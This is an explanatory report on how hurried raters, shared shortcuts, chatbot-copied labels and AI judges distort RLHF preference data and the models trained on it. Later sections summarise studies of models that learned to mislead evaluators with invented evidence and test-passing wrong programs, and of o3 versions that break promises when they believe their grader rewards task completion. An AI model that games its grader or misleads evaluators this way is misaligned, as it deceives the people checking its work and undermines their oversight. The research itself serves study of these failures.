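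Larger reward models don't reliably tolerate more labelling errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets. On the dataset of Anthropic's conversations, a reward model with 350 million parameters kept 89% of its peak accuracy, while one with 7 billion kept only 79%. These percentages make the models look more accurate than they were, because random guessing would score 50%, which is 71% of a peak accuracy of 70%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the RewardBench test was 80.4% with a quarter of its training labels randomised, close to the result with clean data, and 53.2% with all of them randomised. Accuracy fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

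Accuracy can understate how much wrong labels weaken a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in Anthropic's dataset and measured the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses. The gap halved at about 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for one with 2 billion, which correspond to effort shares of 0.67 and 0.35. But at 10% wrong labels, the smaller model's accuracy had fallen by less than a percentage point. The effort-share formula implies that every gap should halve by the time 25% of labels are wrong, so the larger model's gap shrank less than expected. The formula describes a model that matches the label frequencies exactly, which a single pass through the data may not achieve.

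### Whether the errors average out

Random labels favour neither response, so a developer with enough labels might expect the errors to cancel out. Research on training for maths and code, where a program or another model checks the answers, offers some support for this view. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the theory that errors mainly slow learning down as long as the checker remains informative. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disagrees, arguing that an earlier study, in which models improved after training on wrong answers, had left correct answers in the supposedly wrong data.

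Averaging preference labels can show which response is better, but not by how much. A million labels from raters with an η of 0.7 will still favor the better response 78% of the time instead of 90%.

With limited data, the ranking also gets worse. This can be tested with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Halving every score wouldn't change which response wins, so if the selections get worse, the reward model must be ranking responses differently. Wu let reward models choose among up to 64 responses and found that the benefit of choosing shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. The damaged reward models' own scores kept rising with N, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu judged the selections with the reward model trained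 on the original labels, so the results show how far the rankings had moved but not whether people would have noticed.

Wang and colleagues used a separate judge and also found that reward models chose worse responses when labels were reversed. When a Llama reward model trained on the original labels picked the best of 20 responses, its choices beat the starting model's usual response 80.0% of the time. With 40% of the labels reversed, that fell to 69.7%. For a smaller Qwen model, the figure fell from 63.4% to 43.9%, so its choices were worse than the usual response.

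Collecting more labels can recover the ranking, but it costs more. A close comparison needs about 1/η² times as many labels, which is why the earlier example of Google's ratings, with an η of 0.7, needed twice as many. At $2 a comparison, the developer pays about $4 for the information in one careful label. Hourly pay reduces this extra cost but doesn't eliminate it. If careful judgements take 8 minutes and coin flips take 3, as in the earlier illustration, an average label costs $1.63 at $15 an hour, and the same information costs about $3.30. For a pair that careful raters decide 90 to 10, measuring the preference with the same precision takes nearly four times as many labels.

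A developer with a very large dataset may hardly notice the loss. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this rule, doubling the comparisons from 100,000 to 200,000 increases that improvement by only about 3%. Wasting half the labels would then reduce quality only slightly, though the developer would still have paid for them.

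The pattern persisted when random error changed 33.6% of the labels, but it was less exact. Aouad and colleagues suspect that it takes more data to emerge. A model supplied these labels, and its errors fell mostly on close pairs, whereas raters who choose at random would also get easy pairs wrong.

Several raters can also judge the same pair and vote. If each has an η of 0.7 and careful raters prefer A 90% of the time, a majority of three chooses A 88% of the time and a majority of five 93%. Using three votes raises the fitted gap to 1.96, but using five raises it to 2.52, above the true 2.20, because voting removes honest minority opinions as well as careless errors.

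Having three raters label the same pair at $2 each costs $6, which could instead buy single labels for three different pairs. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) studied this choice by simulating different ways to spend a ratings budget. Adding items helped more than adding raters when the goal was to check whether a model matches the majority view, but capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. Their simulations concerned data for testing models, but a reward model also benefits from training on many different pairs, because it can combine what it learns from similar ones. Repeated labels are more useful for measuring how much raters disagree.

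None of this helps much if the mistakes have a pattern. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model lost nearly all its signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Hurried raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But raters who guessed would get only about half of those pairs wrong, and Wu reversed all of them, so the experiment is harsher than random error.

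### Correcting for errors in training

A developer that can't get better labels can change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain, which stops the model from becoming too confident in a single one. With the smoothing set at 15%, for example, the target is an 85% preference instead of 100%. But smoothing treats good and bad labels alike, and it shrinks the gap further. In the example with an η of 0.7, the fitted gap would fall from 1.27 to 0.83.

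Other losses try to reverse the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the share of labels that are wrong. For careless raters, ε is (1 − η) / 2, so the divisor is η. With ε at 0.15, the corrected loss recovers 90% from the observed 78%. The correction assumes that the developer knows ε and that every label is equally likely to be wrong. It also amplifies chance variation, and it fails when η is zero.

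Wang and colleagues propose a loss that needs only an upper limit on the error rate:

loss = −ln((exp(d) + a) / (exp(d) + 1)), where a = ε / (1 − ε)

In this formula, d is the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the other response. When the model scores the other response much higher, d is far below zero, the loss levels off and the label has almost no further influence. The table gives win rates for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with different losses on chatbot conversations and Reddit summaries. Percentages in the headings are the share of labels reversed.

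| Loss | Chat, 0% | Chat, 20% | Chat, 40% | Summaries, 0% | Summaries, 20% | Summaries, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Label smoothing barely helped, but the corrected losses undid most of the damage from the reversed labels. They also did better when the researchers had reversed no labels, possibly because they corrected errors already in the data or because they improve training in some other way.

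Reversing labels at random creates the conditions that these losses assume. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), another robust method, Dr.DPO, beat ordinary DPO at every rate of random error but did worse once 20% or more of the labels were wrong in a way that depended on length. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss that uses features such as length to estimate the chance of error for each pair. The loss outperformed the other robust losses in tests where errors varied from pair to pair, but it depends on finding features that predict real raters' mistakes.

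Filtering removes doubtful labels before training. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs for which a reward model was confident about the better response. This helped when errors were mostly on close pairs, even though the best threshold discarded over half the data. It did nothing for errors spread evenly over all pairs, because the remaining pairs were just as likely to have wrong labels. A filter based on the responses therefore can't remove the labels of a rater who chooses at random on easy and hard tasks alike. Gao and colleagues also measured confidence with the same model that had supplied the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

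A related method reverses doubtful labels instead of discarding them. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in two datasets, then reversed the labels that disagreed with the model, which were 25% of one dataset and 20% of the other. Models trained on the altered labels performed better overall. The method assumes that the reward model is right more often than the raters it contradicts. That may be true on average, but the reversed labels could include those of careful raters who noticed something that most people missed.

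### Haste, disagreement and unsettled preferences

Labels that favour A 78% of the time may come from raters with an η of 0.7 who would prefer A 90% of the time if they were careful. They may also come from perfectly careful raters, 22% of whom prefer B, in which case 1.27 is the correct gap. A developer who has only the pooled labels can't tell which case applies.

Treating honest disagreement as error can make the model too certain. If careful raters split 78 to 22 in favor of answer A and the developer uses robust DPO with ε at 0.22, the corrected preference for A is 100%. Wang and colleagues' loss has the same problem if the developer sets its upper limit too high. Their proof that a high limit is safe assumes that every pair has one right answer, which is reasonable for arithmetic problems but not for comparing two poems.

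Raters may also have no settled preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response:

- Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no opinion but have to give one.
- Constructed preferences are opinions that people form on the spot and that depend on wording or on whatever comes to mind.
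- Measurement artifacts come from failures in the task itself, such as misunderstood criteria or careless reading.

Researchers examined 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which the same person had scored an identical response at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another was shown a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

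Haste could explain some of these cases. A person who wants to finish quickly may well score a greeting at random, and we can't tell from the scores whether they lacked an opinion or didn't bother to form one. Ghafouri and colleagues respond by pointing to a second dataset, PluriHarms, whose creators had excluded people who failed attention checks. The remaining raters distinguished clearly harmless content from clearly harmful content, but 16.7% of their scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, though this evidence doesn't rule out raters who read carefully most of the time and skim the rest.

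People can also fail to notice when their choice has been switched. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the time, and their explanations were about as long as usual. A label from someone who can be misled this easily may not reflect a firm preference, even if they had plenty of time.

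Inconsistent ratings don't necessarily average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Some of this gap may arise because random marks on a 100-point scale average about 50, which lowers the scores of very harmful content. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts when only a few people had rated each one.

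Asking a rater the same question twice can help identify honest disagreement, since people with firm but different views should repeat their answers. Raters may change their answers because they rushed or because their preferences are unsettled, and repetition alone doesn't distinguish the two. To separate them, a vendor could give a randomly chosen group of raters more time and pay them for all of it. If their answers became more consistent, haste was part of the problem. If careful raters still changed their minds, the developer would do better to rewrite the question or record a tie.

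## How raters' shortcuts become the model's habits

When many raters take the same shortcut, such as picking the longer or more confident response, their labels favour that kind of response, whereas random guesses favour none. Preference training can then teach the model to give that kind of response habitually.

### A small bias in the labels, a large one in the model

Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer. Careful raters split evenly between them. Raters make 30% of the judgements in a hurry, and in 80% of those they pick the longer response. The share of labels that favour it is then:

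0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a split of 59 to 41 gives the longer response a score advantage of ln(0.59 / 0.41), or 0.364. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response and β is 0.1, the exact solution makes the longer one exp(3.64), or about 38, times as likely as the shorter one, so the model would write it 97% of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds would be only about 2 to 1. If the hurried raters had flipped coins, the labels would have split evenly and training would have changed nothing.

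A shortcut can also make the worse response more likely than the better one, however many labels the developer collects. If careful raters prefer the shorter response 60% of the time, and hurried raters behave as before, the longer one gets 52% of the labels. With β at 0.1, training on the careful raters' labels alone would make the shorter response 58 times as likely as the longer one, but training on all the labels makes the longer one about twice as likely as the shorter.

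The 30% and 80% figures are invented, and real training usually stops well before reaching the exact solution. The example shows what a shared shortcut could do, but it isn't evidence of how often raters use one.

### Why more labels don't help

With 100 labels for pairs like the first one, the share favouring the longer response could easily fall anywhere from 49% to 69% by chance. With 10,000 labels, the range narrows to between 58% and 60%. Collecting more labels lets the developer measure the biased preference more precisely, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

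Majority voting strengthens the bias toward longer responses. If five raters judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice, the longer response wins 67% of the time, and the odds in its favor in the trained model rise from 38 to 1 to more than 900 to 1. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, points out that raters may all agree and still be wrong.

Testing the reward model may not reveal the problem. Developers often hold back some labels and check how many the reward model predicts. If the same raters supplied those labels, a reward model that always picks the longer response gets 59% of them right, while one that correctly treats the two responses as equal gets 50%. To find the error, developers need labels from people who worked under different conditions, such as with more time.

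### The smart copiers

Raters may have shared a shortcut in an early OpenAI project on training language models with human preferences. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Freelancers working for Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four summaries. They were instructed to penalise information that didn't appear in the text, but not to penalise copying.

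After 60,000 of these judgements, the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news. The researchers called such models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other irrelevant openings. The raters preferred the model's summaries to ones that people had written for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they preferred simply copying the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries, by 55 to 45 on Reddit posts and 60 to 40 on news.

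Copying does help make a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each source and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19. The raters may therefore have been following their instructions when they rewarded copying.

Ziegler and colleagues thought this was only part of the explanation, since it didn't account for the raters' strong preference for copied text over summaries by people. They suggested that some raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. They wrote that this check is very easy, so "labelers who check primarily for copying can work quickly".

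The raters often disagreed with the researchers about which of the four options was best. According to the paper's main text, they agreed 46% of the time on the Reddit summaries and 38% of the time on another task, continuing a story in a positive tone. An appendix instead gives those two figures as the agreement among raters, and lists agreement between researchers and raters as 38% for the summaries and 44% for the stories. Choosing at random would produce 25% agreement, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

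Low agreement among raters could come from guessing, different tastes or a shortcut. But guessing would not have taught the model to copy, so its copying is better evidence of a shared preference among the raters than their agreement rates are.

The cause of that preference is uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues don't report the raters' pay or measure how long each judgement took. They do say that Scale AI had to return labels quickly because the model was training on them as they arrived. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work. This helps explain why the researchers failed to catch the copying, but not why raters rewarded it. The researchers planned to collect future labels in batches, and OpenAI later changed how it managed its raters.

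### Longer answers

Preference training often makes responses longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *A Long Way to Go*, using three datasets and models with 7 billion parameters. They measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. They compared responses of similar length from before and after training to find out how much of the rise in reward came from length.

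| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer response preferred | Average tokens before and after training | Rise in reward not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Votes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

In a further test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. AI judges made these comparisons and may favour longer answers, so the results don't prove that the longer answers were better.

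The reward model amplified a modest bias in the labels. Raters preferred the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most pairs. In the pairs it predicted most confidently, the longer answer had usually won, and most of its confident mistakes also came from favouring the longer answer.

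Removing the length bias from the data had mixed results. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT labels so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On Stack, a model trained with balanced data wrote much shorter answers than the ordinary model, and the AI judges preferred them 57% of the time.

None of this shows that hurry or pay caused the preference for length. The people who voted on the forum weren't working for a vendor, and the dataset with the strongest bias had no human raters. In the worked example, if 19% of judgements were hurried, that would be enough to produce the WebGPT figure, but careful raters who found the longer answers slightly more informative could also produce it.

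### A confident tone

A rater can notice a confident tone in the first sentence, but checking facts takes longer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make AI models write either cautiously or assertively. Raters recruited through the website Prolific then marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

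| Tone the model was told to use | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses had the most errors, but the raters reported the fewest in them. The researchers knew the hypothesis and checked only a few hundred responses, so their figures are estimates of the true rates. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a similar weakness in languages other than English.

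The raters received 60 pence for each pair of responses they checked for several kinds of error, and their median earnings were over £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical pair took less than three minutes, although the instructions asked raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Raters could easily have taken shortcuts. But the rate was the same for every tone, so pay alone can't explain the difference between assertive and cautious responses. It could have made raters rely more on tone, which the researchers could have tested by paying some of them by the hour.

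Simple inattention is also an unlikely explanation. Some pairs included a response to a different request as an attention check, and raters gave that response the lower score over 97% of the time. They read closely enough to notice an irrelevant answer, but that takes much less work than finding a false date in a relevant one.

Separate groups of raters scored the responses for quality and for assertiveness, and the two scores correlated at 0.68. A factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did. A reward model trained on such scores could therefore learn to reward confidence more than accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, which was trained on preferences using a reward model and sounded more assertive than other models whose responses raters thought equally good. They call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in many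 other ways.

Raters could also use formatting as a shortcut, since they can see headings and bullet points without reading the text. Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Singhal and colleagues tested whether responses with tidier formatting win more comparisons. If they do, the same arithmetic applies to formatting as to length.

### Persuasion without accuracy

A model may also learn subtler ways to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

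People judged the models' work before and after training. Evaluators from Upwork had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators could only search for the relevant parts. Students with programming experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
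|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on votes by chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions; reward model trained on judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

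The time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models and did not affect the rewards used in training. The limits were the same before and after training, so time pressure doesn't explain why evaluators accepted more wrong work afterward. They might have caught more errors with more time, but Wen and colleagues had no untimed group for comparison. Pay didn't encourage carelessness either. On the questions, evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

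The programming task comes closest to showing a shortcut turn into a habit. In a pilot, the students had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The trained model then wrote wrong programs that also passed the students' tests, which it had never seen. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it often failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests.

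When the researchers instead rewarded fully correct work, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the deception. That reward imitated a human shortcut, but a program applied it, and the experiment doesn't show why the students wrote so few tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the experiment produced much of the effect. In the question-answering task, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The software also cut the passages so short that the model being trained lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, though it could still learn to argue persuasively.

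They reran one of the two question tasks with the full passages and a newer model, but without human evaluators. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They also found that the software had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they did not repeat that training. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have limited information too.

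Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They object that the original experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary preference training, where a competent developer would supply the passage. The experiment may provide better evidence about hurried rating, since a reward model that scores an argument without the passage is much like a rater who skips the reading. The comparison is loose because the model being trained also lacked most of the text, which a hurried rater wouldn't cause.

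### Strain that raters share

Working conditions could also bias raters in ways that have nothing to do with saving time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that comfort and validate the user immediately, and to like practical advice less. In their model, the share of labels that favour such a response is:

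observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the preference of unstressed raters, f is the share of judgements that raters make under stress, and δ is how far stress shifts the preference. The length example uses the same calculation, with p₀ at 0.5 and both f and δ at 0.3. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, which turns an even split into 53 to 47. With β at 0.1, the exact solution would make the favoured response about 3.3 times as likely as the other.

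Raters at the same vendor often share schedules, rules and upsetting material, so their judgements may shift together. In that case, a developer has less independent evidence than the number of raters suggests. The standard correction divides that number by:

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

In this formula, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' judgements. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't change it.

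Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit method but report no data. They would give models 200 prompts about grief, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measure how soon and how strongly the responses validate the user. If stressed raters had shaped a model, the validation should be concentrated in its responses to the distressing topics. Their planned pilot would compare three stages in the training of one open model. It could show that the measurements are reliable, but not that raters' stress caused any pattern it found.

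A more direct test would check whether raters prefer validation more strongly as they see more distressing material, which would require a vendor's or developer's records. Most public evidence of psychological strain in this industry comes from content moderators, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot responses. Low pay and heavy workloads might contribute to such strain, but the paper doesn't test either.

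### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn to write long or confident answers without knowing who is judging them. A more capable model may instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training.

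Researchers made two copies of each version of the model and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. If a model ignored its grader, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task would not make it break more promises.

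An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the programming style the grader supposedly preferred more than earlier ones, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

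The grader in these experiments was automated, so raters' pay and time pressure played no part. But Højmark and colleagues define a grader broadly enough to include a reward model, which could have learned from hurried raters. The experiments don't test this case, but a model that learned what such a reward model scores highly might pad its answers only when it expected that reward model to score them, and write concisely when it expected a careful reader. Spot checks by careful reviewers could then miss the habit.

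## Raters who use chatbots, and AI judges that replace raters

A rater who uses a chatbot can finish faster than one who skims, and the result is more likely to pass review. Suppose the rater in the earlier example pastes each pair of responses into a chatbot and copies its choice, which takes a minute per pair. At $2 per pair, the rater earns $120 an hour, compared with $40 for hurried work and $15 for careful work. A chatbot saves even more time when the rater must also explain the choice in writing, because it can produce a fluent explanation in seconds.

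Raters on plain hourly pay earn no extra money by using a chatbot, though it saves them effort. If a task has a time limit after which work is unpaid, using a chatbot can raise their earnings per hour worked, because it lets them submit before the limit.

The developer pays for a person's judgement and gets another model's. Suppose careful raters prefer response A 60% of the time, but a popular chatbot picks it only 10% of the time. If raters copy the chatbot for 30% of the labels, the share favouring A is:

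0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

The labels now favour B, and collecting more of them won't help, as with any shortcut that raters share.

A label copied from a chatbot can still be better than a hurried one. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 415 Mechanical Turk workers sorted pieces of research abstracts into categories such as background and method. The workers' labels, combined by the best method, were right 81.5% of the time, and GPT-4's were right 83.6% of the time. Combining the workers' labels with GPT-4's raised accuracy to 87.5%, because the workers were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. If the workers had all copied GPT-4, the researchers would have lost that gain and paid for labels they could have produced themselves.

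### Chatbot use on research platforms

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of chatbot use among crowd workers. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's and applied it to 46 new ones. It flagged 21 of them (46%) as ChatGPT's, or 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold. At that stricter threshold, it labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests that it rarely mistook human writing for ChatGPT's. But the task was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about chatbot use in other work.

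Later measurements vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic researchers. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 83.7% of the 49 participants on Mechanical Turk but only 8% of the 50 on Prolific. Both platforms' participants received the same pay, so the gap must come from something else, such as who used each platform. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

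The suspected chatbot users' answers were longer and more alike. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did, and they more often chose someone they knew. Such answers would mislead a developer trying to learn about human tastes, because they reflect a chatbot's tastes instead.

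Both studies inferred chatbot use from indirect signs. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured it more directly, using chat histories and work records donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of these workers used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of their submissions, and that share did not rise over the period.

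The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.4%. A platform that could identify such people would remove most of the problem, but the existing checks hardly affected them. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same as for other work. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI and they had made a decision on payment.

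The 1% figure could be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues did not examine. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users. Vendors' raters may use chatbots more, since workers in the study were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, which many vendors offer. They may also use them less, since a rater who could lose months of income has more to lose than someone filling in a five-minute survey, and may have monitoring software on the computer.

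### When the copied answer is a label

Prolific's AI detector screens only free text, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions on the platform involved choices, ratings or exact answers. The detector can't screen a preference label because the label contains no writing style to examine.

Checking whether raters agree with one another can make the problem worse. Suppose careful raters agree with each other 73% of the time and with a chatbot 70% of the time, while two raters who copy that chatbot agree 95% of the time. If three in ten raters copy it, a careful rater would agree with a random colleague about 72% of the time and a copier would do so about 78% of the time, so a vendor that ranked raters by agreement would put the copiers first.

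Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way round this. The buyer has a chatbot label the same tasks, then groups the tasks by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, the method checks whether two raters' answers match more often on the same task than on different tasks. Raters who copy the chatbot give the same answer throughout a group, so they score about zero. Careful raters score higher because they also agree on tasks the chatbot got wrong.

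The method did well in tests with simulated cheats, as long as the buyer's chatbot gave answers similar to those of the raters' chatbots. Zhang and colleagues think that catching subtler strategies, such as judging a task carefully and then deciding whether to copy, may require checking many answers directly.

### Chatbot use at vendors

No public study measures how often vendors' raters use chatbots, but vendors acknowledge that some do. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique AI (article reposted in JL's *The Newest Gig Economy*). Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several people who had lost work on OpenAI projects for using AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox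 interviewed, said its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

Reviewers on these projects have to rely on their own judgement, because an internal document tells them not to use AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable. It also tells them not to reveal to raters what made them suspicious. They look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Speed may be a poor clue, since the suspected chatbot users in the drone survey typically took longer than other people, although the difference could have been due to chance. A careful rater who writes formally could also look suspicious.

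Time pressure can lead a rater to use a chatbot. 凤凰网 describes a retail expert whose job was to write requests that a model couldn't answer. When the time allowed for each task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would fail to answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, had it rewrite the text. This is one person's account, but it connects a shorter time limit to a change in behaviour more clearly than most of the evidence from vendors.

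Chris, a television writer in the same report, responded to the pressure in the opposite way. He turned off the timer while he read the instructions, and if he reached the time limit, he finished the task unpaid. That may have protected the quality of his work, but it also made the limit look long enough in the vendor's records. A manager who relied on those records might shorten the limit for everyone.

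Some bad labels are sabotage rather than attempts to earn more. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Reversing a label does twice as much damage as flipping a coin, because a coin flip gives the right answer half the time.

### AI judges

If a model can do the rater's job, a developer can use one openly as an AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building reward models, describes giving AI judges nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples.

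An AI judge earns nothing by finishing early, so piece rates and time limits have no effect on it. It also costs far less than $2 a comparison, so the developer can have it judge every pair several times.

However, AI judges are also biased. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that a judge favours models trained on text from the judge itself, from a model it is derived from, or from another model in its family. A developer that uses one family of models both to write training examples and to judge the results may therefore overestimate its progress. It can at least test for this because it knows which judge it picked, whereas it doesn't know which chatbot raters secretly copied, or for which labels.

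### Rubrics and the people who write them

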